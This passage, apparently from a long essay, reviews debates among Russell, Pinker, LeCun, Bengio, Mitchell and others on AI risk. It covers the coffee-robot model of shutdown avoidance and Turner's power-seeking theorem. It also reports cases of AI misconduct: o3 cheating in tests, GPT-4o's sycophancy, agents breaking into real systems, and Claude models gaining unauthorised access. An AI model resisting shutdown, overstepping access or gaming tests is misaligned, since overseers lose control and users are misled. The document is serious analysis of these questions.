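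Russell illustrated both ideas with an example in the Carnegie Council interview. Designers usually train image classifiers to make as few mistakes as possible, as if all mistakes were equally bad. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another hardly matters, but Google's software labelled a person as a gorilla, which upset people and was a disaster for the company. People use about 20,000 categories for the things they see, so there are some 400 million possible confusions, and nobody has written down how bad each one is. Russell wanted a classifier that is uncertain about how bad each mistake is. It would decline to label some images and ask its designers about others.

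To decide when to decline, the classifier needs to know both how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. Suppose that asking a person carries a penalty of 5 points. A 30% chance of a mistake with a 1-point penalty is an expected loss of 0.3, so the classifier should go ahead. A 2% chance of a mistake with a 1,000-point penalty is an expected loss of 20, so it should ask. Bundy's proposal would help the classifier estimate the probability of a mistake, while Russell's would help it estimate the penalty. In early 2020 Russell said that learning algorithms with uncertainty about the penalties did not yet exist.

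### Pinker and the foolish genius

The psychologist Steven Pinker combined several parts of the slogan in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He described each existing AI system as an "idiot savant" with a "brittle mastery" of the problems it was set up to solve. He also called the advocates' scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine would also have to be able to rewire brains, yet be "so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argued that the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means "is intelligence", rather than an extra that engineers might forget to add.

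Russell answers the part of the claim about the machine by arguing that it can balance all its goals and still harm people, because those goals leave out some of what people care about. It can do so without misunderstanding anyone. Pinker had written that goals are separate from intelligence, so he could not easily argue that intelligence alone would supply the missing ones. He could argue that a machine would be safe if its goal was to do what people mean and it was good at working that out, but this is close to Russell's own proposal.

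The part about the designers is harder to answer, and Pinker and Russell spent much of their Future of Life Institute conversation on it. Pinker said that nobody designs even a stupid product around a single goal. Engineers who want a car to go fast also give it brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. Russell called the difference between one goal and many a "red herring". He argued that a machine's goals, however many it has, together amount to a ranking of possible futures, and that a list of a thousand goals may still need a million more.

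Pinker then argued that engineers would test such a machine thoroughly before they let it control anything. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in how it multiplied. Testing a very capable machine would be much harder, because the testers would have to foresee every way it might use the world to reach its goal.

Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee what a machine might do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everyone without making mistakes. This is a good objection to stories in which the machine predicts everything, but engineers have to rule out every serious failure, while the machine needs to find only one plan that works.

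Later experience supports Pinker's belief that companies would test their machines, but not his confidence in the tests. The Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real systems did so during a test, because of an ordinary mistake in the set-up. The harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

Pinker conceded in the conversation that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell conceded more, saying he did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict the technology. But he insisted that this would happen only if people talked openly about what could go wrong. Pinker worried that such talk could frighten people away from useful technology and draw clever people away from work on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

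Russell and Pinker both used nuclear power as an example. Russell thought that engineers had paid too little attention to the risks, and that as a result the industry had lost the public's trust and the world had lost much of the benefit. Pinker thought that nuclear accidents had killed far fewer people than fossil fuels do, and that exaggerated fear had deprived the world of clean electricity.

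## LeCun and Russell's 2019 debate on Facebook

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued to Russell in a public discussion on Facebook that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Pinker had made a similar argument, that nobody clever enough to design an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to release it untested. Both arguments were about the stupidity of the designers rather than the machine.

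### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

The discussion began when LeCun posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article he had written with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in humanity's ancestors, who were often violent primates. Intelligence helped those primates win status and reproduce, but it doesn't create a wish for power any more than horns do. Orangutans, for example, are among the cleverest animals but live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They write that AI systems never went through natural selection and "did not need to evolve a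 survival instinct", so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

That last remark is close to the orthogonality thesis, so Zador and LeCun accept half of Bostrom's case. Unlike Davis and Marcus, they don't rely on the hope that common sense will make a machine decent. But they leave out the other half of Bostrom's case, instrumental convergence. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but a machine without that history could still have another reason to survive.

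The article repeats the charge of distraction, again without evidence. It lists weapons, lost jobs and "failures in life-critical applications" as more likely dangers, and only the last resembles the complaint that AI is too stupid.

### The coffee robot

The transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) includes a comment by Elliot Olds, who wrote that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it would earn less if switched off. He said he had never seen LeCun address this.

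Russell then described a simpler machine as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model that lists an agent's possible situations and actions, the chances of what happens next and the reward for each result. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell said that the robot "will necessarily press that button", even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

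Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and that the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off first. The robot compares two plans:

- If it leaves the human alone, it expects 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
- If it disables the human, it expects 1.

The robot presses the button for a gain of 0.01. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone when *c* is above 0.01. A penalty only a fiftieth as large as the loss from failing to get the coffee would be enough. This supports LeCun, who said that simple terms in the objective would prevent the behaviour.

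The necessary penalty depends on what the robot stands to lose. If *p* is the chance that the human switches it off and *V* is the value of everything it would then fail to deliver, it presses the button when

*p* × *V* > *c*

With a penalty of 0.02, the robot behaves well at a 1% risk of shutdown and badly at a 10% risk. If a shutdown would make it lose 1,000 future cups of coffee, the penalty must be above 10 even at a 1% risk. Designers could choose an enormous penalty, so its size is not the main difficulty.

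A harder problem is that the penalty covers only the button, a gap like the one Russell found in Vardi's ban on disabling the switch. If the robot locks the kitchen door to keep the human out, it expects a reward of 1 and incurs no penalty. The designers have to think of each such route before the robot finds it, which is Russell's side of the argument. A broader penalty on anything that makes a shutdown less likely would cover every route, but it would also penalize the robot for making good coffee, because satisfied people seldom switch it off.

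### LeCun's answers

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked him what he thought of Russell's point. LeCun accurately summarised it as the claim that a robot "can't fetch you coffee if it's dead" and would therefore protect itself. He also complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. In the passage LeCun pasted, Russell calls LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and says that people have explained this to him "in very simple terms", but does not use the word "stupid".

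LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has brought the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
3. They would have to be incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms when the machine does something they had not foreseen.
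4. Even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The first point is true of a robot with one cup to deliver, but not of one with a standing order. The third point matters most because it does not require anyone to foresee everything. But a robot with a fixed objective has the same reason to prevent changes to that objective as it has to prevent a shutdown. If the designers plan to add a term that would make it deliver half as many cups, the change would halve its reward under its current objective.

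Bengio came closest to this objection later in the thread, when he wrote that a machine might surpass people in ways that "could foil our attempts at setting objective functions". LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful AI to set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to judge another's output. Bengio, who knew the method well, objected that such judges tend to be biased and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing one kind of output over and over.

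Russell called the fifth idea "frankly terrifying" and said he supposed America's gun lobby would approve. Bengio took him to mean that the defensive machines would carry weapons and could themselves be misaligned. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than an army, with authority only over other AI systems. The rule that specialised machines always win also looks doubtful now that companies use general-purpose language models for jobs that once needed separate programs.

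Zador instead questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan, since people might retaliate. If an attack has a 5% chance of failing and preventing the delivery, attacking is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the human alone. This correction to the example is sound, but it protects people only from weak robots, because attacking becomes the better plan again once the chance of failure drops below 1%.

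Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid. He also compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador replied by comparing the killer robot to answering "find X and Y that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural or likely.

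The analogy is weaker than it looks, because every answer to that equation is equally good, whereas an optimising machine looks for the best plan. Zador may well be right that few of the best plans involve killing anyone, but his force field suggests that a great many involve taking control away from people.

Russell had called his example "a simple mathematical observation" that nobody could address. That description is accurate for the MDP itself, but how closely a real robot's situation would resemble the MDP is not a mathematical question. Russell's joke about arithmetic did not answer Zador on that point.

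### Brakes and seat belts

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" he asked. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee machine able to kill people without also giving it priorities that put a human life above coffee. She asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Unlike LeCun, she described alignment as an unsolved research problem, though she was optimistic that combining symbolic reasoning and machine learning would help.

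Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute answered that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that people have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough. Russell answered Rossi, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He cited social media feeds that maximise clicks, photo software that minimises its total number of errors and, borrowing from the inventor Danny Hillis, oil companies that maximise profit.

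A little later, LeCun wrote that there would be mistakes, as with any new technology, and that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. These examples are some evidence against his own position. The people who built those cars were not stupid, and they included brakes, but they left out a safeguard whose value became obvious only after many crashes. That history fits both Russell's belief that capable designers leave out safeguards and LeCun's belief that they add them later.

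Summing up, Bengio thought the main question was whether people could handle misaligned values, and he considered it likely but not certain that they could. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of 8 million lives, so both attitudes are easy to understand. LeCun and Zador never said whether they accepted the figure.

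Bengio also asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would act stupidly or greedily, even if sensible people knew how to build safe machines. The others had hardly discussed this worry, and it is the best reply in the thread to LeCun's argument about foolish designers. If 50 organisations can build a dangerous machine, and each independently has a 98% chance of including the right safeguards, the chance that all 50 do so is only about 36%. LeCun's defensive machines were meant for such a case, but he did not bring them up again when Bengio raised it.

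### The objective Facebook gave up

LeCun told Russell that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also restricted clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared. LeCun found this "unremarkable", because people correct bad side effects when they appear.

Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had dropped the objective for being the wrong one. He said the platform was not very intelligent but was extremely powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its designers had still given it the wrong objective.

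The episode supports LeCun and Russell on different points. LeCun had said that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to do this, yet a company with many excellent engineers had done it on an enormous scale. LeCun could answer that people would take more care with a superintelligent machine than with a news feed. But people take extra care only when they recognise a danger, and clicks presumably looked like a fair measure of what users enjoyed.

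However, Facebook did change the objective, and the software did nothing to prevent it. People noticed the problem, and the company had access to the system and was willing to act. Russell questioned that willingness. He thought the feed was probably still maximising some fixed objective inside a profit-maximising corporation, "which means we cannot switch it off".

Neither man said how much damage the old objective had done before Facebook replaced it, or offered evidence that the new one was better. So the episode shows that a company can correct an objective, but not whether Facebook did it soon enough.

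### Whether correction comes in time

Towards the end, LeCun listed points on which he and Russell might agree. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. People should be able to adjust the details by training the machine, much as they educate children, as well as by reprogramming it. He suggested that the remaining risk was of accidentally producing a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a badly designed objective that somehow could not be modified. He thought that risk was small.

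That is a fair statement of the disagreement, and better than any in the article. Correction works if people can notice a fault and repair it before the damage becomes permanent. Bengio ended the thread by arguing that there would be less time for this as AI becomes more capable. More capable agents can more easily exploit a gap between their objective and the common good, and each error does more harm, which does not "leave much time and warning to react".

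LeCun had also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed. He described oil companies as powerful maximisers of a fixed objective that had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and then outwitted everyone else. Corporations are an imperfect model of a machine because they consist of people, but the example shows how slow correction can be, since scientists noticed the problem long ago and it is still not fully corrected. LeCun had earlier remarked that the laws people use to control corporations and governments occasionally fail, and that this is a more immediate existential threat than AI. Unless he was thinking only of weapons, those failures are also accidents, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that existential threats must be designed.

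LeCun's strongest argument was that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. People trained each system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned. He said that machines could invent new strategies in games and simple simulations, but that they learned far too slowly for the real world. He compared the debate to arguing about the sex of angels, because nobody yet had even the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine.

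Russell answered that people don't need to know how a future machine will achieve its objective to see the problem with giving it a fixed one. This is his argument against the standard model, and it holds if future machines fit that model. LeCun argued that nobody knew whether they would, and he accurately described most systems then in use.

His description no longer fits, because AI agents now make plans and carry them out over many hours, and some have broken into real computer systems on their own initiative. These agents were developed from language models, whose goals nobody writes down, so they are not quite what either man had in mind.

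### Turner's theorem

Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence was real, and wished he had finished before the debate. He later judged the exchange too confused to use as a newcomer's introduction to the subject. He thought everyone had failed to ask how likely it is, given a particular environment and some beliefs about which objectives a machine might have, that seeking power is the best policy or the one that training produces. He did credit Zador and LeCun with asking why an objective that people choose should reward the pursuit of power.

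Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave a formal answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The paper cites both the article and the thread as examples of the view that such fears come from treating machines as if they were human. Its theorems concern optimal policies, which are rules of behaviour that earn the highest possible reward in a Markov decision process (MDP).

A robot at a junction illustrates the argument. One corridor leads to a switch that turns it off for good, and the other leads to three connected rooms, where it can stay as long as it likes. Being switched off and staying in each of the rooms are four possible outcomes, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10 in some order, and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, six give the 10 to being switched off, and the robot turns itself off. In the other 18, it does better by staying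 on. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would stay on in 99% of cases.

No survival instinct enters into this. The robot avoids the switch in most cases because being off is one outcome and staying on keeps many outcomes available. Turner and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for any set of rewards in environments with the right symmetry. They define power as the ability to do well under many different objectives:

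Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*s* is the agent's situation, and *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets there. *V*(*s*) is the most it can earn from there on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The average is over possible objectives. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it cannot change, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. If the reward in each place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a switched-off robot has a power of 0.5, because it must take whatever reward that state gives. In the three rooms it can pick the best, so its power is 0.75.

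The theorem refutes the claim that people worry about power-seeking machines only because they imagine them as human, but it does not refute LeCun's better argument. The theorem gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose one on purpose and could choose one of the six in which the robot has no reason to avoid being off. Turner and colleagues admit this, adding only that it may be hard to specify an objective that does not reward the wrong kind of power. They also say that real machines are rarely optimal and, unlike the robot in the example, seldom see their whole environment. They had not worked out when a machine that seeks power in their sense takes power from others.

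Turner later turned against this line of work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named the power-seeking paper as one of two he had written. He argued that counting possible objectives does not show which ones training will produce. By the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything general, because far more networks memorise their examples than find the rule behind them, yet in practice they often find the rule. He also thought that reward in modern training mainly sets how strongly each example changes the network, and need not become the network's goal.

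Turner was arguing against the idea that lightly trained language models will become schemers by default. He still worried about people who build agents and give them large projects, and he agreed in the comments that very long training towards outcomes in the world might be a very bad idea. Companies have since trained models much more heavily with rewards. Turner had also said there was not a single case of a system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward, a claim that is harder to maintain after Højmark and colleagues' results with o3.

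In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that advocates tend to conflate: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that neither Turner's theorem nor the usual informal arguments establish the third claim, which is the one advocates need.

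In the coffee robot example, Thorstad is saying that *c* might be large. Russell's robot gives the human no weight, but a machine that had picked up even a rough version of human values would give the human a good deal. An advocate can answer that *V* might be large too, since a machine with vast ambitions has more to gain by pushing people aside. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but thinks nobody has shown it to be likely. To show that modern systems understand values well enough, he asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, as in Russell's example. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But o3 also knew what its users wanted, and it still cheated in METR's tests.

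### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o also provided a good test of LeCun's belief in correction. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of the model used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

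The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The cause was close to what Russell and LeCun had argued about. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

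Some invented scores show how this can happen. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The designers gave the safeguard too little weight, even though it was still in place.

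LeCun had recommended both safeguard terms and the ability to add new terms later. OpenAI had both, and a new term helped cause the fault. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written rules for the model discouraged it. But no test before release measured flattery. The other tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

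Still, OpenAI corrected the problem less than a week after the release began, while Facebook took years. The example strongly supports LeCun's view. Users noticed the flattery almost immediately, OpenAI had kept the old version, and the model did nothing to prevent its own replacement. The advocates worry about cases where those conditions fail because the harm is slow, the machine hides it, or nobody can switch back.

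Even this fault reached many people, since 500 million were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 2025). Restoring the old version did not remove the underlying tendency. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem across the industry and that fully solving it would require substantial changes in how companies train their models.

### LeCun in 2026

LeCun's view has hardly changed. He left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and founded AMI Labs. In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and called the recent incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In one of those incidents, that July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what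 they've been asked to do," LeCun said, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

Russell could agree with almost all of that, since his main example is a machine that does exactly what people asked and causes harm. In 2019 LeCun argued that designers would not be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. Now he says that some leading companies built them horribly and that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. He may be right that better engineers would have prevented the incidents, but his earlier reassurance depended on how engineers would actually behave.

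He also still thinks that present AI is too weak to be a threat. In Seoul on 12 October he said that it is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean report 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He added that progress will be gradual, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear, and that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jets. But in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, though he expects that "we will still be their boss".

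Bengio held a middle position in the thread, but his view has since changed considerably. By November 2026 he was warning of "huge dangers", in the words of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers"* (2026).

LeCun wants to replace language models with systems that are "controllable and safe by design", as he said in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he favours machines driven by explicit objectives, with built-in guardrails. He told Manyika that people would give such a machine a target state, and it would use its model of the world to search for a sequence of actions to reach that state. The coffee-robot calculation applies more directly to this design than to a language model, because the machine really would compare plans by how well they reach a stated goal, and its designers would have to write guardrails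 against every harmful plan it might find.

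## Mitchell's objection to Russell

LeCun and Russell had argued about how people would write a powerful machine's objective. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, argued in the *New York Times* on 31 October 2019 that nobody could simply write one for a machine with general intelligence. She was responding to Russell's *Human Compatible* and to an article he had published in the newspaper earlier that month.

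### Goals that grow with intelligence

Mitchell's *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* starts from Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Bostrom had defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human brains even in "general wisdom and social skills". Mitchell could not see how a machine with those skills would lack common sense.

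Mitchell thought Russell and Bostrom imagined intelligence as something pure, which engineers could separate from emotion, bias and the need for sleep and then combine with a computer's speed and precision. She argued that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system", and that nobody can easily separate emotions, desires and a sense of self from it. She thought the same would be true of a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived in human society and culture, and engineers could not easily "insert" or "align" them. Common sense, values and social judgement would temper how it pursued them.

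Davis expected engineers to add a moral sense when machines needed one. Mitchell argued that this separate step would be unnecessary, because a machine could not become generally intelligent without acquiring values along the way.

Mitchell believed that general intelligence cannot exist apart from the supposed shortcomings of human thought, though she wrote, "I can't prove it." She was more confident about timing, stating in a parenthesis, without argument, that a generally intelligent machine would take "many decades, if not centuries".

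Mitchell's best illustration comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had supervised her doctorate. In 1979 he asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered, "perhaps not". A person's neurons constantly perform elaborate calculations, but nobody can load a grocery bill into them and read off the total. Hofstadter thought this was lucky, because people with access to their own neurons would be overwhelmed. Mitchell concluded that a thinking machine might contain fast arithmetic circuits but be unable to use them in its thinking.

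### Brittle machines and wise ones

A year earlier, Mitchell had endorsed the "too stupid" framing. In her *Times* article of November 2018, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), she quoted Domingos's sentence and argued that the main danger was people trusting AI too much and giving it too much autonomy. She gave examples of how brittle AI systems were. Google Translate put "the pig in the pen" into French with the word for a writing pen. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level were lost when the background colour changed. Inconspicuous stickers could make a car's vision system read a stop sign as a yield sign. In her view, all these programs failed because they did not understand what they were processing in any humanlike way.

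Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) takes the same position. Ranking near-term worries in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, she writes that "the opposite of superintelligence is the real problem". She also quotes Mullainathan, who says he is far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence because a machine can make many good decisions and then fail spectacularly on an event that did not appear in its training data.

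The 2018 and 2019 articles fit together as an argument with three premises:

1. A machine without common sense is brittle, so it is dangerous only where people trust it too far.
2. A machine cannot acquire common sense without also acquiring human values and social judgement.
3. A machine with those values and that judgement would not pursue its goals in a monstrous way.

If all three are true, the capable machine with bad goals that Russell feared cannot exist. Mitchell's version of the framing is the most complete, because Domingos and Bundy had described the machines of their day and left open what a much smarter one would do.

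The first premise is weaker than Mitchell's examples suggest. *Ten Years Away*, Kassan's admiring review of the book, quotes her remark that the weakest kindergartner in a school chess club is smarter than AlphaGo. That is true in her sense of the word, but AlphaGo beat the best Go players in the world. A machine that lacks common sense can still be strong at some things, and one as good at hacking as AlphaGo was at Go would be a serious danger. Mitchell could answer that some dangerous skills, such as persuasion, require an understanding of people, but that is less plausible for finding flaws in software.

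### Russell's answer and the podcast debate

Before Mitchell's article appeared, Russell had addressed the general idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will develop the right goals on its own. In the extract from his book in *IEEE Spectrum*, he credits the philosopher David Hume with refuting it. He adds that a self-driving car accepts any address as its destination, and that making it a better driver will not make it refuse addresses divisible by 17.

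Neither point refutes Mitchell. Hume held that reason alone cannot supply goals, which come from the passions, but Mitchell was claiming that a generally intelligent machine would have something like passions. The car accepts any address because engineers built it to, so it is the kind of narrow system she was contrasting with a general one. A human taxi driver would also accept any address, but would refuse to drive through a crowd to save a passenger five minutes, and that judgement is part of being a good driver.

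Russell's remark that reinforcement learning works with any reward signal is a better reply. If designers can reward a learning system for anything, the values it acquires depend on what they reward as well as on how intelligent it becomes.

Mitchell did not answer Russell's best argument either. Russell's *Times* article, as reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), describes social media algorithms that maximise clicks by manipulating people's preferences, just before it introduces the climate machine. Such algorithms can do harm without misunderstanding anyone, but Mitchell discussed only the climate machine, which is easy to ridicule.

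Mitchell also left out Russell's remedy, a machine that remains uncertain about what people want. So the two agreed that engineers should not expect to insert a complete set of goals. If Mitchell was right that people could not easily *align* such a machine's goals, its makers would have less control than Russell hoped, and safety would depend on how well it was brought up.

Some sceptics go further than Mitchell did and say that superintelligent machines will never arrive. Russell had already compared them to a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff and tells the passengers that the fuel will run out first.

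Russell and Mitchell debated each other in February 2021 on the Munk Debates podcast, in an episode called *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. Russell argued for the motion in the title and Mitchell against it. According to the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell compared a machine with a fixed objective to King Midas, and said that AI needed a new foundation but nobody knew how long that would take "and how long we have left". Mitchell replied that seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than expected. She was more worried about surveillance, biased systems and systems that people could not trust.

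*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an online commentary, gives more of the argument. Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions, and that nobody should call a machine superhuman if it burned all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. In reply, Russell cited the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of putting everything people mean by "good" into a single objective.

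The commentary concludes that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendliness or helpfulness. On this reading, they did not really disagree about whether powerful machines would be dangerous.

This oversimplifies their disagreement. Mitchell claimed that a machine cannot have the ability Russell described without also acquiring something close to friendliness, and Russell denied it. One of them is wrong, whatever they call the two qualities. But the commentary does identify the question they should have debated, which is whether there could be dangerous machines with the ability but not the friendliness.

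A reader's comment beneath it answers Mitchell more directly than Russell did. The reader accepts that a capable machine may well tell the difference between what people say and what they mean. Mitchell, however, seemed to assume that the machine would then examine its own training in the same way and correct any difference between its goals and the ones its makers intended. But grown children often notice that their wishes differ from the ones their parents hoped to give them, and keep their own anyway.

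### What Mitchell conceded

Two months after the podcast, Mitchell went further in an interview with Jeremie Harris, who was himself worried about existential risk, *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021). She said people probably evolved big brains to cope with a complicated social life. She believed that a machine able to understand and predict people would have to "grow up like our children" in a culture, and that it would absorb values and objectives of its own rather than wait passively to imitate its makers.

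Harris suggested to Mitchell that a machine's plan might be dangerous in a subtle way, rather than obviously crazy like killing everyone to reduce emissions. He said most ways of maximising a single measure could be catastrophic for people. Mitchell had not seen that subtlety in Russell's work, but called it "a good counter-argument" to her position. She gave the example of Bitcoin, which brilliant people created to decentralise money, and said they may not have foreseen how much its mining would damage the environment.

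The example counts against her third premise. Bitcoin's creators had grown up in human society and had as much common sense as other people, yet they built a system with a serious unintended side effect. A machine with humanlike judgement could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Mitchell then said that stock-market programs already cause such accidents and that unintelligent machines with too much autonomy were "much more of a threat".

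Harris then asked about sociopaths, giving Hitler as an example of a bright man who did not relate to others as he should. Mitchell thought this a poor analogy for a machine, because even sociopaths have emotions and grew up among other people. Her reply fits her second premise but weakens her third, because she added that such people can be "fairly intelligent" and "cause great damage". When Harris asked whether a superintelligent system that people had raised badly might threaten humanity, she said, "It's possible," and called the risk very distant. She therefore accepted that a capable machine could have bad goals, but did not worry about it now because she thought it was far in the future.

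Harris also remarked that even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse would presumably be worth acting on. Suppose somebody is 90% sure of each of Mitchell's three premises, and the premises are independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one is false. This is not the chance of catastrophe, because people might never build the machine, or might control it if they did. But an argument that depends on three premises and that nobody can prove is a weak reason to do nothing.

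Mitchell named a test that would change her mind about whether a machine was generally intelligent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under strict rules that let expert judges question it for hours. She would be very surprised if a machine passed this version. Passing would reveal little about the machine's goals, though, since a good liar might also pass.

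Mitchell later criticised Russell's remedy more directly. In a December 2022 essay for *Quanta*, from which Mind Matters (2022) printed extracts, she discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's values from their behaviour, much as Russell wanted. She wrote that people often act against their own values, that values change over a lifetime and that nobody has settled whose values a machine should learn. She thought kindness was far more complex and dependent on context than anything machines had learned with this method. These serious objections to Russell's proposal also make her 2019 article less reassuring, because a machine might become capable in many other ways before anybody taught it kindness.

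In June 2023 Mitchell and LeCun opposed Bengio and Tegmark in a second Munk debate, on whether AI research poses an existential threat. *munk ai debate confusions and possible cruxes*, by a researcher on the other side, reports that she denied any existential risk from AI in the foreseeable future. It repeats an objection already made to Davis, that an agent can know what people consider right without caring about it. It also makes a newer argument about timing. Even if language models were a dead end, as both its writer and Mitchell believed, other researchers were already working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body. To be sure that human-level AI was more than 30 years away, she would have to be sure that neither those efforts nor any future idea would succeed sooner.

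### Machines raised on text

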